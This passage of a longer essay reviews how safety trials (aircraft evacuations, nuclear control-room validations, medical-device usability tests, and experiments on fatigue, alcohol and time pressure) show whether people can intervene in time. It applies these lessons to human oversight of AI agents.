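The 90-second aircraft evacuation is the most elaborate and most criticized of these trials. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993) argued in *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* that the volunteers often don't resemble the passengers on a real flight. More elderly passengers, children or people with disabilities would probably slow the evacuation. The FAA changed the required mix of ages and sexes in 1993. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) reported in *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* that the FAA had not updated the mix since, although the average American gained over 30 pounds between 1960 and 2016.

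The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body, points out that Airbus even assessed participants' agility before the trial of its A380 airliner. This was a sensible way to prevent injuries, but airlines don't screen their passengers for agility.

Some participants also have a reason to want the aircraft to pass. The Society notes that they can include the manufacturer's employees, and that the crew often come from the first airline to order the aircraft and have recently had evacuation training. Everyone on board expects an evacuation soon after boarding and knows there is no fire, so people tend to cooperate.

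Passengers are less orderly in real evacuations than in trials. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied 46 evacuations for *Emergency Evacuation of Commercial Airplanes* (2000). Among passengers who answered its questionnaire, 29% had seen people pushing and 12% had climbed over seats. However, 42 of the 53 who climbed had been in a single severe accident that broke several seats. An orderly trial may therefore imitate a minor evacuation fairly well but a disaster poorly.

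Luggage is a problem even in minor evacuations. The trial puts bags on the floor as obstacles, but nobody tries to take them because they don't belong to any of the participants. Of the 419 passengers in the NTSB survey who had brought a bag into the cabin, 208 tried to take one with them, most often for money, a wallet or credit cards. Two-thirds of the flight attendants who replied named luggage as an obstruction. Only 44% of the passengers returned the questionnaire, so the true share may be different. Crew members also described passengers taking bags or trying to in 12 of 40 evacuations between 2008 and 2018 that the Inspector General later reviewed.

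FAA officials told the auditors that measuring the effect of luggage would not be meaningful, because the problem was already known and the research could injure volunteers. But the size of the delay matters when the limit is 90 seconds, and people can't work it out just from knowing that bags slow passengers down.

The trial also has no smoke, and the argument about injuries is harder to dismiss here. As the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, even an ordinary trial injures some participants, and one with smoke would probably injure more.

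The conditions of a trial can greatly affect its result, as McDonnell Douglas's evacuation trials of the MD-11 show. The company first tried to certify the aircraft for 410 passengers in October 1991, in complete darkness and with crew from different countries, who coordinated poorly. It tried again 14 months later, using platforms instead of slides. It had calculated that 62 seconds without slides was equivalent to 90 seconds with them, and everyone got out in 56 seconds. Some of the improvement may have come from better procedures, because the company had held three other evacuations between the two attempts to test different arrangements of flight attendants.

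Replacing trials with calculations prevents injuries, but the calculations can rest on old evidence. The Inspector General found that one approval in 2018 relied partly on a trial from 1974. In another case, the manufacturer used figures about 12 years old, which showed people getting out through a particular door in under 90 seconds. Figures about 3 years old were available, and they showed that evacuation through the same door would have taken too long.

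The auditors also found an error in the FAA's account of its own evidence. The agency had told a passengers' group that several aircraft, including the Boeing 737-300 and the Airbus A320, had undergone full trials with every row of seats 28 inches apart. The manufacturers' reports showed wider spacing for both of these aircraft.

Despite these faults, the NTSB wanted to keep full trials. It argued that they had revealed badly designed escape slides, which the manufacturers then fixed, and had led to changes in the number and position of cabin crew. A trial can be worth running for the problems it uncovers, even if passing it proves little.

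### The FAA's reply and what has changed

The FAA defends the trial as a benchmark. Every new airliner faces the same time limit under the same conditions, so a pass shows that the aircraft meets the same minimum as those before it. In its written reply to the 2020 audit, the agency said that the auditors had overstated the trial's importance and neglected other rules, such as those on fire-resistant materials and emergency lighting, which give people more time to escape. It added that the important question in an accident is whether people can get out in the time they have. The same question applies to overseeing an AI agent, where the five steps of an intervention have to fit within the time budget.

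The defence works as long as the missing hardships would slow evacuation from every aircraft by about the same amount, but they might not. A passenger struggling with a suitcase can block the only aisle of a narrow aircraft, while on a wider aircraft, others may be able to use the second aisle. Two designs with identical trial results could then perform very differently in an accident.

Regulators use the result not only for comparison but also to limit how many seats an airline may install. The Inspector General objected that no other standard claims to show how many passengers can get out safely. Crew numbers depend on a similar demonstration by the airline. In 2025, American Airlines completed one with seven flight attendants on a Boeing 787-9P, which has eight exit doors, and the FAA accepted seven as the minimum, according to CBS News' *Sens. Duckworth, Baldwin call on FAA to study impact*.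 Flight attendants' unions want at least one attendant at every door. The airline says it still assigns eight to ten.

Real evacuations often take longer than 90 seconds. In five accidents between 2009 and 2016, the Inspector General found times ranging from 1 minute 48 seconds to 5 minutes. The FAA replied that these times have no bearing on the certification limit, because the conditions were different. That is true, but the trial leaves out a source of delay. In four of the five accidents, the cabin crew and the pilots failed to communicate properly. A certification trial begins with a clear signal, so it can't measure how long a confused crew would take to decide to evacuate.

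People can survive an evacuation that takes longer than the trial's 90-second limit. After a Japan Airlines aircraft collided with a coast guard plane in Tokyo in 2024, the evacuation took between 11 and 18 minutes, and everyone on the airliner survived. The fire left them far more than 90 seconds to get out. If a fire spread faster, an aircraft that passed the trial might still take too long to evacuate.

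Reform has been slow. Before the audit, the FAA had last amended the trial in 2004, making it safer for participants but no more realistic. The auditors recommended that the agency regularly collect data on real evacuations and keep records of manufacturers' trials and calculations. The FAA accepted both recommendations and promised to carry them out by the end of 2021. It had also begun its own evacuation experiments in 2019, but these did not include luggage, children, older people or people with disabilities.

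Congress ordered a more realistic study in 2024, with a deadline of May 2025. In spring 2026, two senators complained to the FAA that it still wasn't finished. The consumer group Travelers United points out in *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 has 2 major problems in emergency evacuation* that even when the study is finished, the law won't require the FAA to adopt every recommendation or retest existing aircraft. For now, the agency is trying to persuade passengers to leave their bags behind. The Daily Beast's *FAA Reveals the Deadly Mistake Passengers Are Making* describes the FAA's 2026 campaign, which uses the slogan "Save a Life, Not a Bag".

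### What a perfect score can rule out

Even a perfectly realistic trial would leave a statistical problem, because it tests only a few of the people who will use the product. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of all users would fail the task, and that the testers choose $n$ of them at random and test each one separately. The probability that everyone succeeds is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If one user in ten can't put a suit on in time, the chance that all six people in a trial succeed is $0.9^6$, or about 53%, so the suit would pass more often than not. A suit with a failure rate of 26% would still pass about one time in six.

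The same formula shows how high the failure rate could be before a perfect score becomes surprising. By convention, statisticians often treat a result as surprising if its probability is below 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If all 15 participants in a trial stop an AI agent in time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 18%, so the result is compatible with almost one user in five being too slow. Fifteen is a common number of participants in usability tests of medical devices. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 people without a single failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

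The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be much lower. It is the highest rate that the trial leaves plausible. A similar calculation works for rules that allow some failures. Applied to the lowest score that passes, it gives these results:

| Lowest passing score | Example | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Escape respirator | 63% |
| 9 of 12 | IMO lifejacket, first attempt | 53% |
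| 6 of 6 | IMO non-insulated suit | 39% |
| 18 of 20 | Invented rule for stopping an AI agent | 28% |
| 15 of 15 | Perfect score in a test with 15 people | 18% |
| 90 of 100 | Packaging, one test period for older adults | 16% |
| 59 of 59 | Perfect score in a larger trial | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | Perfect score in a very large trial | 1% |

The packaging rule allows ten people to fail, yet it gives a lower bound than a perfect score from 15 people.

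These figures assume that the participants are a random sample of the real users and that one person's result doesn't affect another's. Both conditions are hard to meet. The 215 attempts in the Canadian suit experiment came from only 32 people, so they are much weaker evidence than 215 attempts by different people would be. The Norwegian participants put on their suits in groups and were free to look at each other, so one person's mistake could spread. The bound also applies only to the kind of people and conditions in the trial, so a perfect score from 299 rested students in a warm room would be very little evidence of how tired sailors would do on a freezing deck.

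Requiring everyone in a large trial to succeed also means that good products will often fail. Suppose that only 1% of users can't operate a control in time. In a trial with 59 people, the probability that all of them succeed is $0.99^{59}$, or about 55%, so the control would fail the trial almost half the time. A trial that tests 124 people, 65 more, and allows up to two failures gives the same upper bound of 5%, and the same control would pass it about 87% of the time.

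### One evacuation is one result

An aircraft evacuation trial may involve hundreds of people, but the pass rule depends on a single evacuation time for the whole group, so the formula can't treat each person as a separate test. One group does one run, so $n$ is 1 and the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. If the result is recorded only as a pass or a fail, a successful evacuation rules out only an aircraft that would fail almost every time.

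The recorded time does add some information, since an aircraft that empties in 60 seconds is more reassuring than one that takes 89. How much more depends on how much the time would vary if other groups repeated the trial, and a single run can't show this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft takes 92 seconds on average and that its times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. It would still have a 40% chance of meeting the 90-second limit on any one attempt.

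The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point in 1993, warning that nobody can calculate a margin of error or a confidence level from one evacuation. It contrasted this with car crash tests, which manufacturers can repeat as often as they like because the occupants are dummies. Aircraft manufacturers avoid repeating evacuations because people get injured and, to a lesser extent, because a trial of a wide-body airliner could cost more than $2 million at the time. Someone testing whether people can stop an AI agent would have less reason to avoid repetition, since nobody gets injured and a simulated mailbox costs little to refill.

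## How are controls tested when the operators are trained?

Many overseers of AI systems will be employees with at least some training, so testing their equipment on first-time users may be a mistake. But training makes failures harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the interface, the training or the person, and testers need a way to tell which. Nuclear regulators and makers of medical devices have long dealt with this problem.

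### Validating a whole control room

In a US nuclear power plant, a senior reactor operator supervises the control room while at least one reactor operator stays at the controls. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a control room's design before anyone builds or alters its panels. Every operating plant also has a simulator that closely matches its control room.

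Examiners use simulators to decide whether to license an operator, and designers use them to test whether a control room works, which is called validation. According to NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, these are distinct processes. A crew that mishandles a simulated accident in a licensing examination may fail. In a validation, the crew already has the necessary training, so the same mistake may be evidence of a flaw in the design.

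Chapter 11 of NUREG-0711, the Commission's manual for reviewing human factors (third revision, 2012), covers validation. Crews work through complete scenarios on a simulator that reproduces the finished control room, including its alarms, software and written procedures. The crews should resemble the plant's future operators, and the organisers may not choose unusually good operators or people who helped with the design. Some runs use the smallest crew the plant plans to employ.

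The scenarios range from routine operation to serious accidents, and some include failed instruments or displays. Crews don't know in advance what will happen. The organisers record the state of the plant, the crew's actions, their workload, and how well they understand what is happening and what is likely to happen next (their situation awareness). Before the runs, the applicant decides which measures determine acceptance and which only help to explain the results. If a crew fails an acceptance measure, the applicant must resolve the problem before the Commission accepts the design.

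A validation tests much more of an intervention than a lifejacket trial does, because the crew has to notice and diagnose the fault. Like the aircraft evacuation, though, it produces few results for each scenario, because each crew provides only one and few crews are available. Running the same crew through ten scenarios shows how well the design works for different faults, but it reveals little about how other crews would do.

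### Time available and time required

In some emergencies, such as when a software fault disables the automatic protection, a plant relies on its crew to act by hand before a deadline. For these actions, chapter 18 of the Commission's *Standard Review Plan* calls for comparing the time available with the time required. The time available comes from an engineering analysis of how soon the plant would pass a safety limit. The time required runs from when the crew notices the first alarm to when they complete the action. The applicant estimates it by listing the steps, adds a margin for uncertainty, and then times real crews in the simulator.

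In the final validation, the crews' average time should be no longer than the estimate. Each crew must also finish with the margin to spare. If $t_{\text{crew}}$ is a crew's time, $m$ the margin and $T$ the time available, every crew has to satisfy

$$t_{\text{crew}} + m < T$$

In an invented example, 30 minutes are available, the estimate is 18 minutes and the margin is 6. Four crews take 14, 16, 17 and 25 minutes, so their average matches the estimate. The design fails because the slowest crew's time plus the margin is 31 minutes, even though every crew beat the deadline and a rule based on the average alone would have passed the design.

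The margin can also cover conditions too dangerous to include in a trial. NUREG-1852, the Commission's 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires, separates feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can demonstrate it within the time available. To call it reliable, the plant must also show that enough time is left over for conditions the demonstration left out, such as smoke, and for differences between crews. Aircraft evacuation trials have no such allowance for smoke or luggage. It is hard to decide how large the margin should be, because a demonstration without smoke can't show how much smoke would slow people down.

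AI agents will often leave operators much less spare time. Hughes and colleagues point out that events in a control room can unfold over hours or days, whereas pilots may have seconds or less. Allowing an extra ten minutes is sensible in a power plant, but it is impossible when an agent can do irreversible damage in seconds.

### Students and former operators on the same tasks

Licensed operators are scarce, and their simulators are in use for training. The Commission therefore set up a research programme to see how much it could learn by studying university students. In the first experiments, Hughes and colleagues recruited 156 students with no experience of running a power plant. The students learned how to find instruments on the panels, follow procedures and repeat instructions back to a supervisor. They had two attempts to score at least 80% in each of three training phases. The final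 sample excluded four students who didn't complete the training successfully.

The remaining 152 used either a desktop computer with a mouse or a large touchscreen, on panels that the researchers had simplified. They checked the state of an instrument, opened or shut a valve, and watched a gauge for changes. When watching a gauge, they had to click whenever the reading changed, which happened 60 times in five minutes. They did this with four gauges in a row.

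The researchers then tested 18 former operators, all employees of the Commission who had worked in commercial plants, the nuclear navy or both. They had two hours of training and did the same kinds of task in pairs on touchscreens, with an experimenter as supervisor. Their panels had the full number of instruments and the original technical labels. This was meant to make the simulator harder for the experts, so that both groups would face similar mental demands.

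In both groups, watching gauges was the hardest task. The former operators rated its workload at 38 on a 100-point scale, compared with 24 for checking and 25 for operating valves. Their rates of success did not match the students' nearly as well:

| Result | Students, desktop | Students, touchscreen | Former operators, touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge changes missed | 28% | 43% | 51% |
| Valve actions performed correctly | 60% | 28% | 83% |

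The figures for former operators are averages over the two jobs in each pair. On touchscreens, the former operators were far better than the students at working the valves, but they missed even more gauge changes. They also clicked about 70 times on average when nothing had changed. This doesn't show that experience makes people worse at watching, because 18 people is a small group and the fuller panels may have made it harder to find the right instruments. But the results don't support relying on experienced staff to make up for a display that requires constant watching.

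A trial with only the students might have led researchers to reject touchscreen valves that former operators could use fairly well. The students also did better with a mouse than with a touchscreen, but it is unknown whether former operators would too, because the researchers tested former operators only on touchscreens. The students with touchscreens made more errors than the desktop group, yet reported less effort and rated their own performance higher, much like the people who struggled with immersion suits they called easy.

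In *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) make a stronger case for using students. They compared 71 students with the 18 former operators on the same type of touchscreen simulator and found no significant difference in overall workload, either in participants' own reports or in measurements of heart activity and blood oxygen in the brain. They concluded that trained students can serve as models of experts.

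That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two groups are the same, especially when one has only 18 people. With groups of 71 and 18, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so it would often miss a moderate one. Similar workload also doesn't mean similar success, because a student and an operator can find a valve equally tiring to operate even if only one of them opens it correctly.

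### From touchscreens to a full-size control room

*Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) next tested whether the results would hold in a realistic control room. It analysed 24 crews of two former operators each. Nine crews, apparently the same 18 people as before, used the touchscreens. The other 15 used a full-size simulator with physical switches and gauges, which had come from a decommissioned plant. Both groups dealt with a loss of all alternating-current power, but the full-size simulator required 69 steps and the touchscreens 48.

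Watching for changes was again the most demanding task overall, except for the second operator in the full-size control room, who had only one such task in the scenario. Crews in the full-size room reported a higher workload during the tasks but less frustration, perhaps because they were used to physical controls. Hughes and colleagues concluded that results from digital simulators carry over to older control rooms only under certain conditions.

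The full-size simulator made it hard to record operators' performance, so the researchers couldn't check whether success rates carried over. They scored communication instead. Former operators completed 57% to 67% of their exchanges with the supervisor correctly, depending on the task, compared with 83% to 91% for the students in the earlier experiments. But the former operators mostly lost marks for leaving out an acknowledgement or confirmation, and they still carried out their instructions with relatively few errors. Scoring people on how well they follow a script can rank beginners above professionals who know which parts they can usually skip. The skipped parts may still matter, because the script exists to catch the occasional misunderstanding.

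The Commission has since used the same facility to study automation. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared automation that waits for the operator's consent with automation that acts unless the operator objects. Giving the automation more freedom sped up some responses but didn't consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios operators felt more rushed. Removing approval requests from an oversight interface might therefore make the overseer's job harder, which is a reason to test both versions with people.

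### Medical devices and the number 15

A nuclear validation evaluates a crew, but many medical devices have a single user, such as a specialist nurse or a patient at home. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how manufacturers should test such devices. Participants use the finished device in a realistic setting without treating a real patient. For example, a nurse might program an infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a controlled rate, while alarms sound and a colleague asks questions. The pump's tube empties into a container.

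The test has to include every critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if someone did it wrongly or not at all. Harm includes compromised medical care. Setting the dose on an infusion pump is critical, while changing the display language might not be. The severity of the possible harm determines whether a task is critical, so a manufacturer can't leave one out by arguing that mistakes are unlikely. For an oversight interface, stopping an agent that can move money would be critical even if the agent almost never misbehaves.

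Participants should get the same training as real users. Because people forget, the FDA also wants a gap between the training and the test, which may be an hour in some cases and a day or longer in others. A gap is also useful when testing overseers, since an employee may first need the emergency stop months after learning to use it.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If nurses and patients will both use a pump, the manufacturer should test at least 15 of each, because a test with 25 nurses and 5 patients could miss a problem that affects only patients. The number comes from research on finding faults in software. Laura Faulkner's *Beyond the Five-User Assumption* (2003) describes a test in which 60 people used a time-sheet program. She repeatedly drew random groups from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems each group had found. Groups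 of five found 85% on average, but one found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%.

The formula for a perfect score also applies here, because a problem goes unseen only if no participant runs into it. With 15 participants, a problem that affects one user in five has a 96% chance of appearing. The chance falls to 79% for a problem that affects one in ten, and to 14% for one in a hundred. Fifteen people are therefore enough to expose most of the common faults, but not to show that failures are rare. Faulkner's percentages have a similar limit, because they are based only on problems that appeared among her 60 participants.

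### Why the FDA wants causes

A test with 15 people can't establish a failure rate, so the FDA doesn't set a passing score. Instead, manufacturers have to investigate every failure and close call on a critical task. They watch each participant and afterwards ask what the person was thinking. Then they decide whether the cause was the device, its instructions, the training or something artificial about the test, and whether a design change would reduce the risk.

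If 14 of 15 nurses set the correct dose on a pump and one sets ten times too much, the pump would pass a rule that required 90% success, but the count would not show why the one nurse failed. If she says the decimal point was too faint to see, the pump has a flaw that could cause the same error for anyone in poor light, despite the 14 successes. If she says she entered an absurd dose on purpose because no patient was there, the problem is with the manufacturer's test.

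However, manufacturers interpret the failures in their own tests and have an interest in blaming the participant or the test. The FDA can challenge their explanations, but it has no numerical limit on failures that automatically decides the result. A pass rule like the one for lifejackets is cruder but harder to dispute. An organiser could also set a maximum number of failures in advance and still investigate each one.

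### Alarms, procedures and AI advice in a chemical plant

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the Polytechnic University of Turin in which 92 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were university staff. Each had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three faults, starting with a broken pressure controller and ending with a failure in the reactor's cooling.

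The participants worked in four groups. The first had paper procedures and an unranked list of alarms, and the second had the same procedures with the alarms ranked by urgency. The third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had all of this plus an AI system that suggested what to do.

People with unranked alarms took longer to react and respond than the other groups. They opened more screens than they needed, acknowledged more alarms, and sometimes followed the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which alarm mattered most. People with ranked alarms still attended to minor ones. During the last fault, the supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of the 92 did.

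Many people in the fourth group ignored the AI system's suggestions and used the on-screen procedures. Some didn't notice the suggestions at first, and others used them only when they had no time to work through a full procedure. When the suggestions and procedures seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI system. Showing the same guidance twice in different words can give users the extra work of reconciling the two versions.

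In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a related analysis of 47 participants, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found that people with AI support performed better and reported a lower workload than those without it. They also warned that AI support might reduce situation awareness and encourage people to rely on it too much. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report the same trade-off in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, but the two teams overlap so much that this is hardly independent confirmation. To detect overreliance, a trial needs to include some deliberate errors in the AI system's advice, because people who follow it blindly will get excellent scores if it is always right.

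The most useful finding may have come from a mix-up between two buttons. After one participant clicked the emergency shutdown by mistake, the team made the button blue. The button for closing a window was also blue, and another participant then clicked the shutdown when trying to close a window. One false intervention among 92 people would barely change a success rate, and most pass rules would allow it, but its cause was obvious and a different colour would be an easy fix.

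### When beginners can stand in for professionals

The students could take part in the Commission's experiments because the researchers chose tasks that people can learn quickly and perform by following rules, and left out any that depend on understanding how a reactor works, such as diagnosing a fault that no procedure covers. Tests of AI oversight have the same limit. Testing beginners can show whether people notice an alert and find the stop button, but not whether a database engineer would recognise that an agent's next command will delete the wrong records, because most beginners couldn't read the command.

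Testing beginners is also more useful for finding weak points than for predicting how many professionals will succeed. The students and former operators agreed on which task was hardest, but their success rates with the valves differed by 55 percentage points. For the same reason, a time budget that works for trained staff may be too short for newcomers, and students' times would be a poor guide to how long professionals need.

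A product that beginners can use safely may not be safe for experts, because experts bring habits from other equipment. Hughes and colleagues note that a red light means an open valve in a commercial nuclear plant and a closed one in the military. Seven of the 18 former operators had served in the nuclear navy. Someone with that background could misread a light that a student who had learned only one meaning would read correctly. Similarly, an employee who has used one AI tool for years might press its old stop key after the key has changed.

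Lin and colleagues have a better argument for testing beginners when the technology is new. Nobody has long experience with a control room that doesn't exist yet, and its future operators may have more in common with today's students than with today's operators. Many overseers of AI agents are similarly inexperienced now. If a company plans to put office staff in charge of an agent after an afternoon of training, the right participants are office staff with that much training.

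When the work does require professional operators, the Commission's researchers first test many combinations of tasks and displays on beginners to find where errors are most likely, then test operators in those situations on more realistic equipment. This saves the operators' time, but it can miss problems that only experienced people have. Some of the operators' sessions should therefore cover situations in which the beginners had no trouble.

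## How do impairment and time pressure affect people who supervise automation?

An employee carefully trained to oversee an AI agent may still have to stop it at four in the morning, after a few drinks, or with ten seconds left. Researchers have studied most of these conditions in people who supervise other automation, usually one condition at a time. The effects can be unexpected; in one experiment, tired people were better than rested people at catching the automation's mistake.

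### Sleep loss

In that experiment, published in 2011, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within safe limits. When a fault occurred, an alarm went off and an automated aid suggested the cause. Half the students had to make the repair themselves, while the other half had an aid that would also carry it out once they agreed. Both groups could check the diagnosis before acting by opening gauges and graphs.

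Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students started with the night session. The aid's diagnoses were all correct until late in the second session, when the experimenters planted a wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who encountered it during the day accepted it, compared with 1 of the 16 who encountered it at night.

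The students checked more when they were tired. At night they opened 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and they took 22.7 seconds to order a repair instead of 19.6. They probably knew they were tired and took extra care to compensate. They also reported more effort at night and responded more slowly to a side task, which suggests they had less attention to spare.

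This is encouraging, but the main result is based on only one wrong diagnosis by the aid per person. If tiredness made no difference, a gap this wide would still occur about 4% of the time. With 1 failure among 16 people, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, so tired people may accept wrong advice much more often than this group did. The experimenters had also warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, and an alarm signaled every fault. Tired overseers who must notice a problem without an alarm might do much worse.

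Extra care didn't help with everything. For the last 40 minutes of each session, the students had to find faults without the aid. Those who had used the more automated version found them more slowly at night than during the day, although the statistical evidence was borderline. An AI agent that needs only a click of approval might similarly keep a tired overseer's results good until it fails and the overseer has to do the work by hand.

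Tiredness may also do more harm when the problem is unfamiliar. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment on high-stakes decisions. The experiment suggests that sleep deprivation makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected. This doesn't necessarily contradict the life-support experiment. A tired person can carefully compare a diagnosis with a known set of readings, but working out that an agent is doing something nobody foresaw takes more flexible thinking.

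### Waking up to take over

An engineer on call may be asleep when an alert arrives. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 people who slept in a driving simulator while the simulated car drove itself. They had slept only about four hours the night before. On three drives, they had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep in a reclined seat. Then the seat moved upright, a warning tone sounded and a recorded voice told them to take over. If they didn't press a button on the steering wheel within 30 seconds, the car stopped.

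The length of the nap made little difference, but the stage of sleep did. Participants made more driving errors after waking from the deeper stages than when they had already been awake. However, they took clearly longer to press the button only after the lightest stage, with a non-significant trend after deeper sleep. A test based on response time could therefore pass people who respond promptly and then drive badly.

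The physical measurements were also mixed. After people woke from deeper sleep, their brain activity still showed more of the slow waves typical of sleep, but their hearts beat faster. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the sudden demand was stressful. They advise against waking people from deeper sleep. If it is unavoidable, they recommend allowing enough time for people to recover before they take over.

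How long people should wait between waking and working depends on the job. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, the first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and the incident that followed injured seven passengers. The incident report identified grogginess after sleep as the main cause.

For many AI agent failures, a 15-minute wait would use up all the time available to respond. The simulated car handled this better by stopping by itself if nobody responded. An agent that pauses when it sends an alert would also give the person on call time to wake up properly, provided that pausing leaves everything in a safe state.

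### Alcohol

People on call are also often at home in the evening, when they may have been drinking. In *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*, Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues (2018) tested 36 drivers in a realistic simulator. They compared a placebo with blood alcohol levels of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many European countries, and 0.08%, the limit in most US states. A simple task distracted the drivers from the road until the car needed them to take over.

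At a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, drivers took longer to start driving again and controlled their steering and speed less well. At 0.05%, fewer measures were worse, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. An experiment with 36 drivers can easily miss a small effect, so this doesn't show that 0.05% is harmless.

Little other research exists to settle the question. *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving* (Dong, Cha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 articles and found that few covered automated vehicles and that researchers had tested only a limited range of alcohol levels.

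Because a takeover request also alerts the driver that it is time to act, the experiment doesn't show whether someone who has been drinking would notice a problem without an alert or catch bad advice. People who have been drinking may not take the extra care that tired students took, because alcohol can make people overestimate how well they are doing. Researchers could test this safely with a simulated mailbox, just as they study drunk drivers in a driving simulator.

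### Cold hands and gloves

Cold and gloves mainly make it harder to physically intervene. An overseer on a loading dock or an offshore platform may know what to do but be unable to press the right button. Cold numbs the fingertips and stiffens the hand, and fine movements become noticeably harder once finger skin cools to about 15 °C. Gloves keep the hands warmer, but they make it harder to feel the edges of a button and easier to press two at once. Most phone touchscreens detect a bare finger electrically, so they may not respond to a thick glove.

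In the US immersion-suit trial, people pick up a pencil and write after an hour in cold water. This tests grip and basic dexterity, but someone who passes might still be unable to type "stop" on a phone. A trial for an oversight interface should therefore use the actual phone or control panel, with the gloves people wear at work.

A test with gloves also needs a comparison with bare hands, much as the US trial compares people walking with and without the suit, because an interface can be hard to use even in a warm room. Some students struggled with touchscreen valves, and if researchers had tested them only in gloves, they might have blamed the gloves for the difficulty.

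### Judging advice against the clock

People in a hurry may rely more on an automated system because they have less time to form their own judgement. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people to decide whether two photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

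The less time people had to look, the more often they changed their answer after seeing the system's. They did so for 17.7% of pairs at 2 seconds and 14.8% at 10 seconds, a small effect of just under a quarter of a standard deviation. The system's answers raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9% and helped most at 2 seconds.

It is less clear whether haste made people accept more wrong advice. At every time limit, some people switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one. On pairs where the system was wrong, accuracy fell from people's first answers by 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The differences between time limits weren't statistically significant, though the smaller fall at 10 seconds is consistent with an effect of haste. Each person saw only two wrong answers from the system at each time limit, so the experiment was unlikely to detect any but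 a large difference.

People also rejected a lot of good advice. Their final answers were wrong 21.1% of the time, but they would have been wrong only 7.7% of the time if they had always agreed with the system. Accepting all of the system's errors would therefore explain only 7.7 percentage points, so at least 13.4 points came from overruling correct answers. Most of the wrong answers in this experiment were false interventions, not misses.

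*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) provides clearer evidence that haste makes people follow poor advice. Participants solved logic puzzles that involved choosing a medicine for a sick alien. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. To create time pressure, the researchers showed some participants a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. It turned red at zero, but people could still answer.

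In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, people agreed with poor recommendations 51% of the time without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timer kept working fast after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Practice may have caused a similar problem in the experiment with immersion suits on a moving platform.

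The second experiment therefore used 316 new people, each of whom worked for 20 minutes either with the timer or without it. Some got no advice, some saw it together with the puzzle, and some had to give their own answer first:

| | Average score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle | Agreed with poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
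| Advice after own answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, the timer raised agreement with poor recommendations by 18 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. That figure overstates how often people accepted something harmful, because "poor" recommendations included medicines that worked but weren't the best. The average score hardly fell, though, so looking only at scores would have hidden a large change in how critically people treated the advice.

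### Asking for the overseer's own answer first

The timing of the advice seems to matter. With the timer running, people who had to answer before seeing the advice agreed with poor recommendations 44% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw it straight away. The people who answered first also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. That delay is reasonable for a request that can wait, but if harm becomes permanent after 50 seconds, the average person who answered first would act too late.

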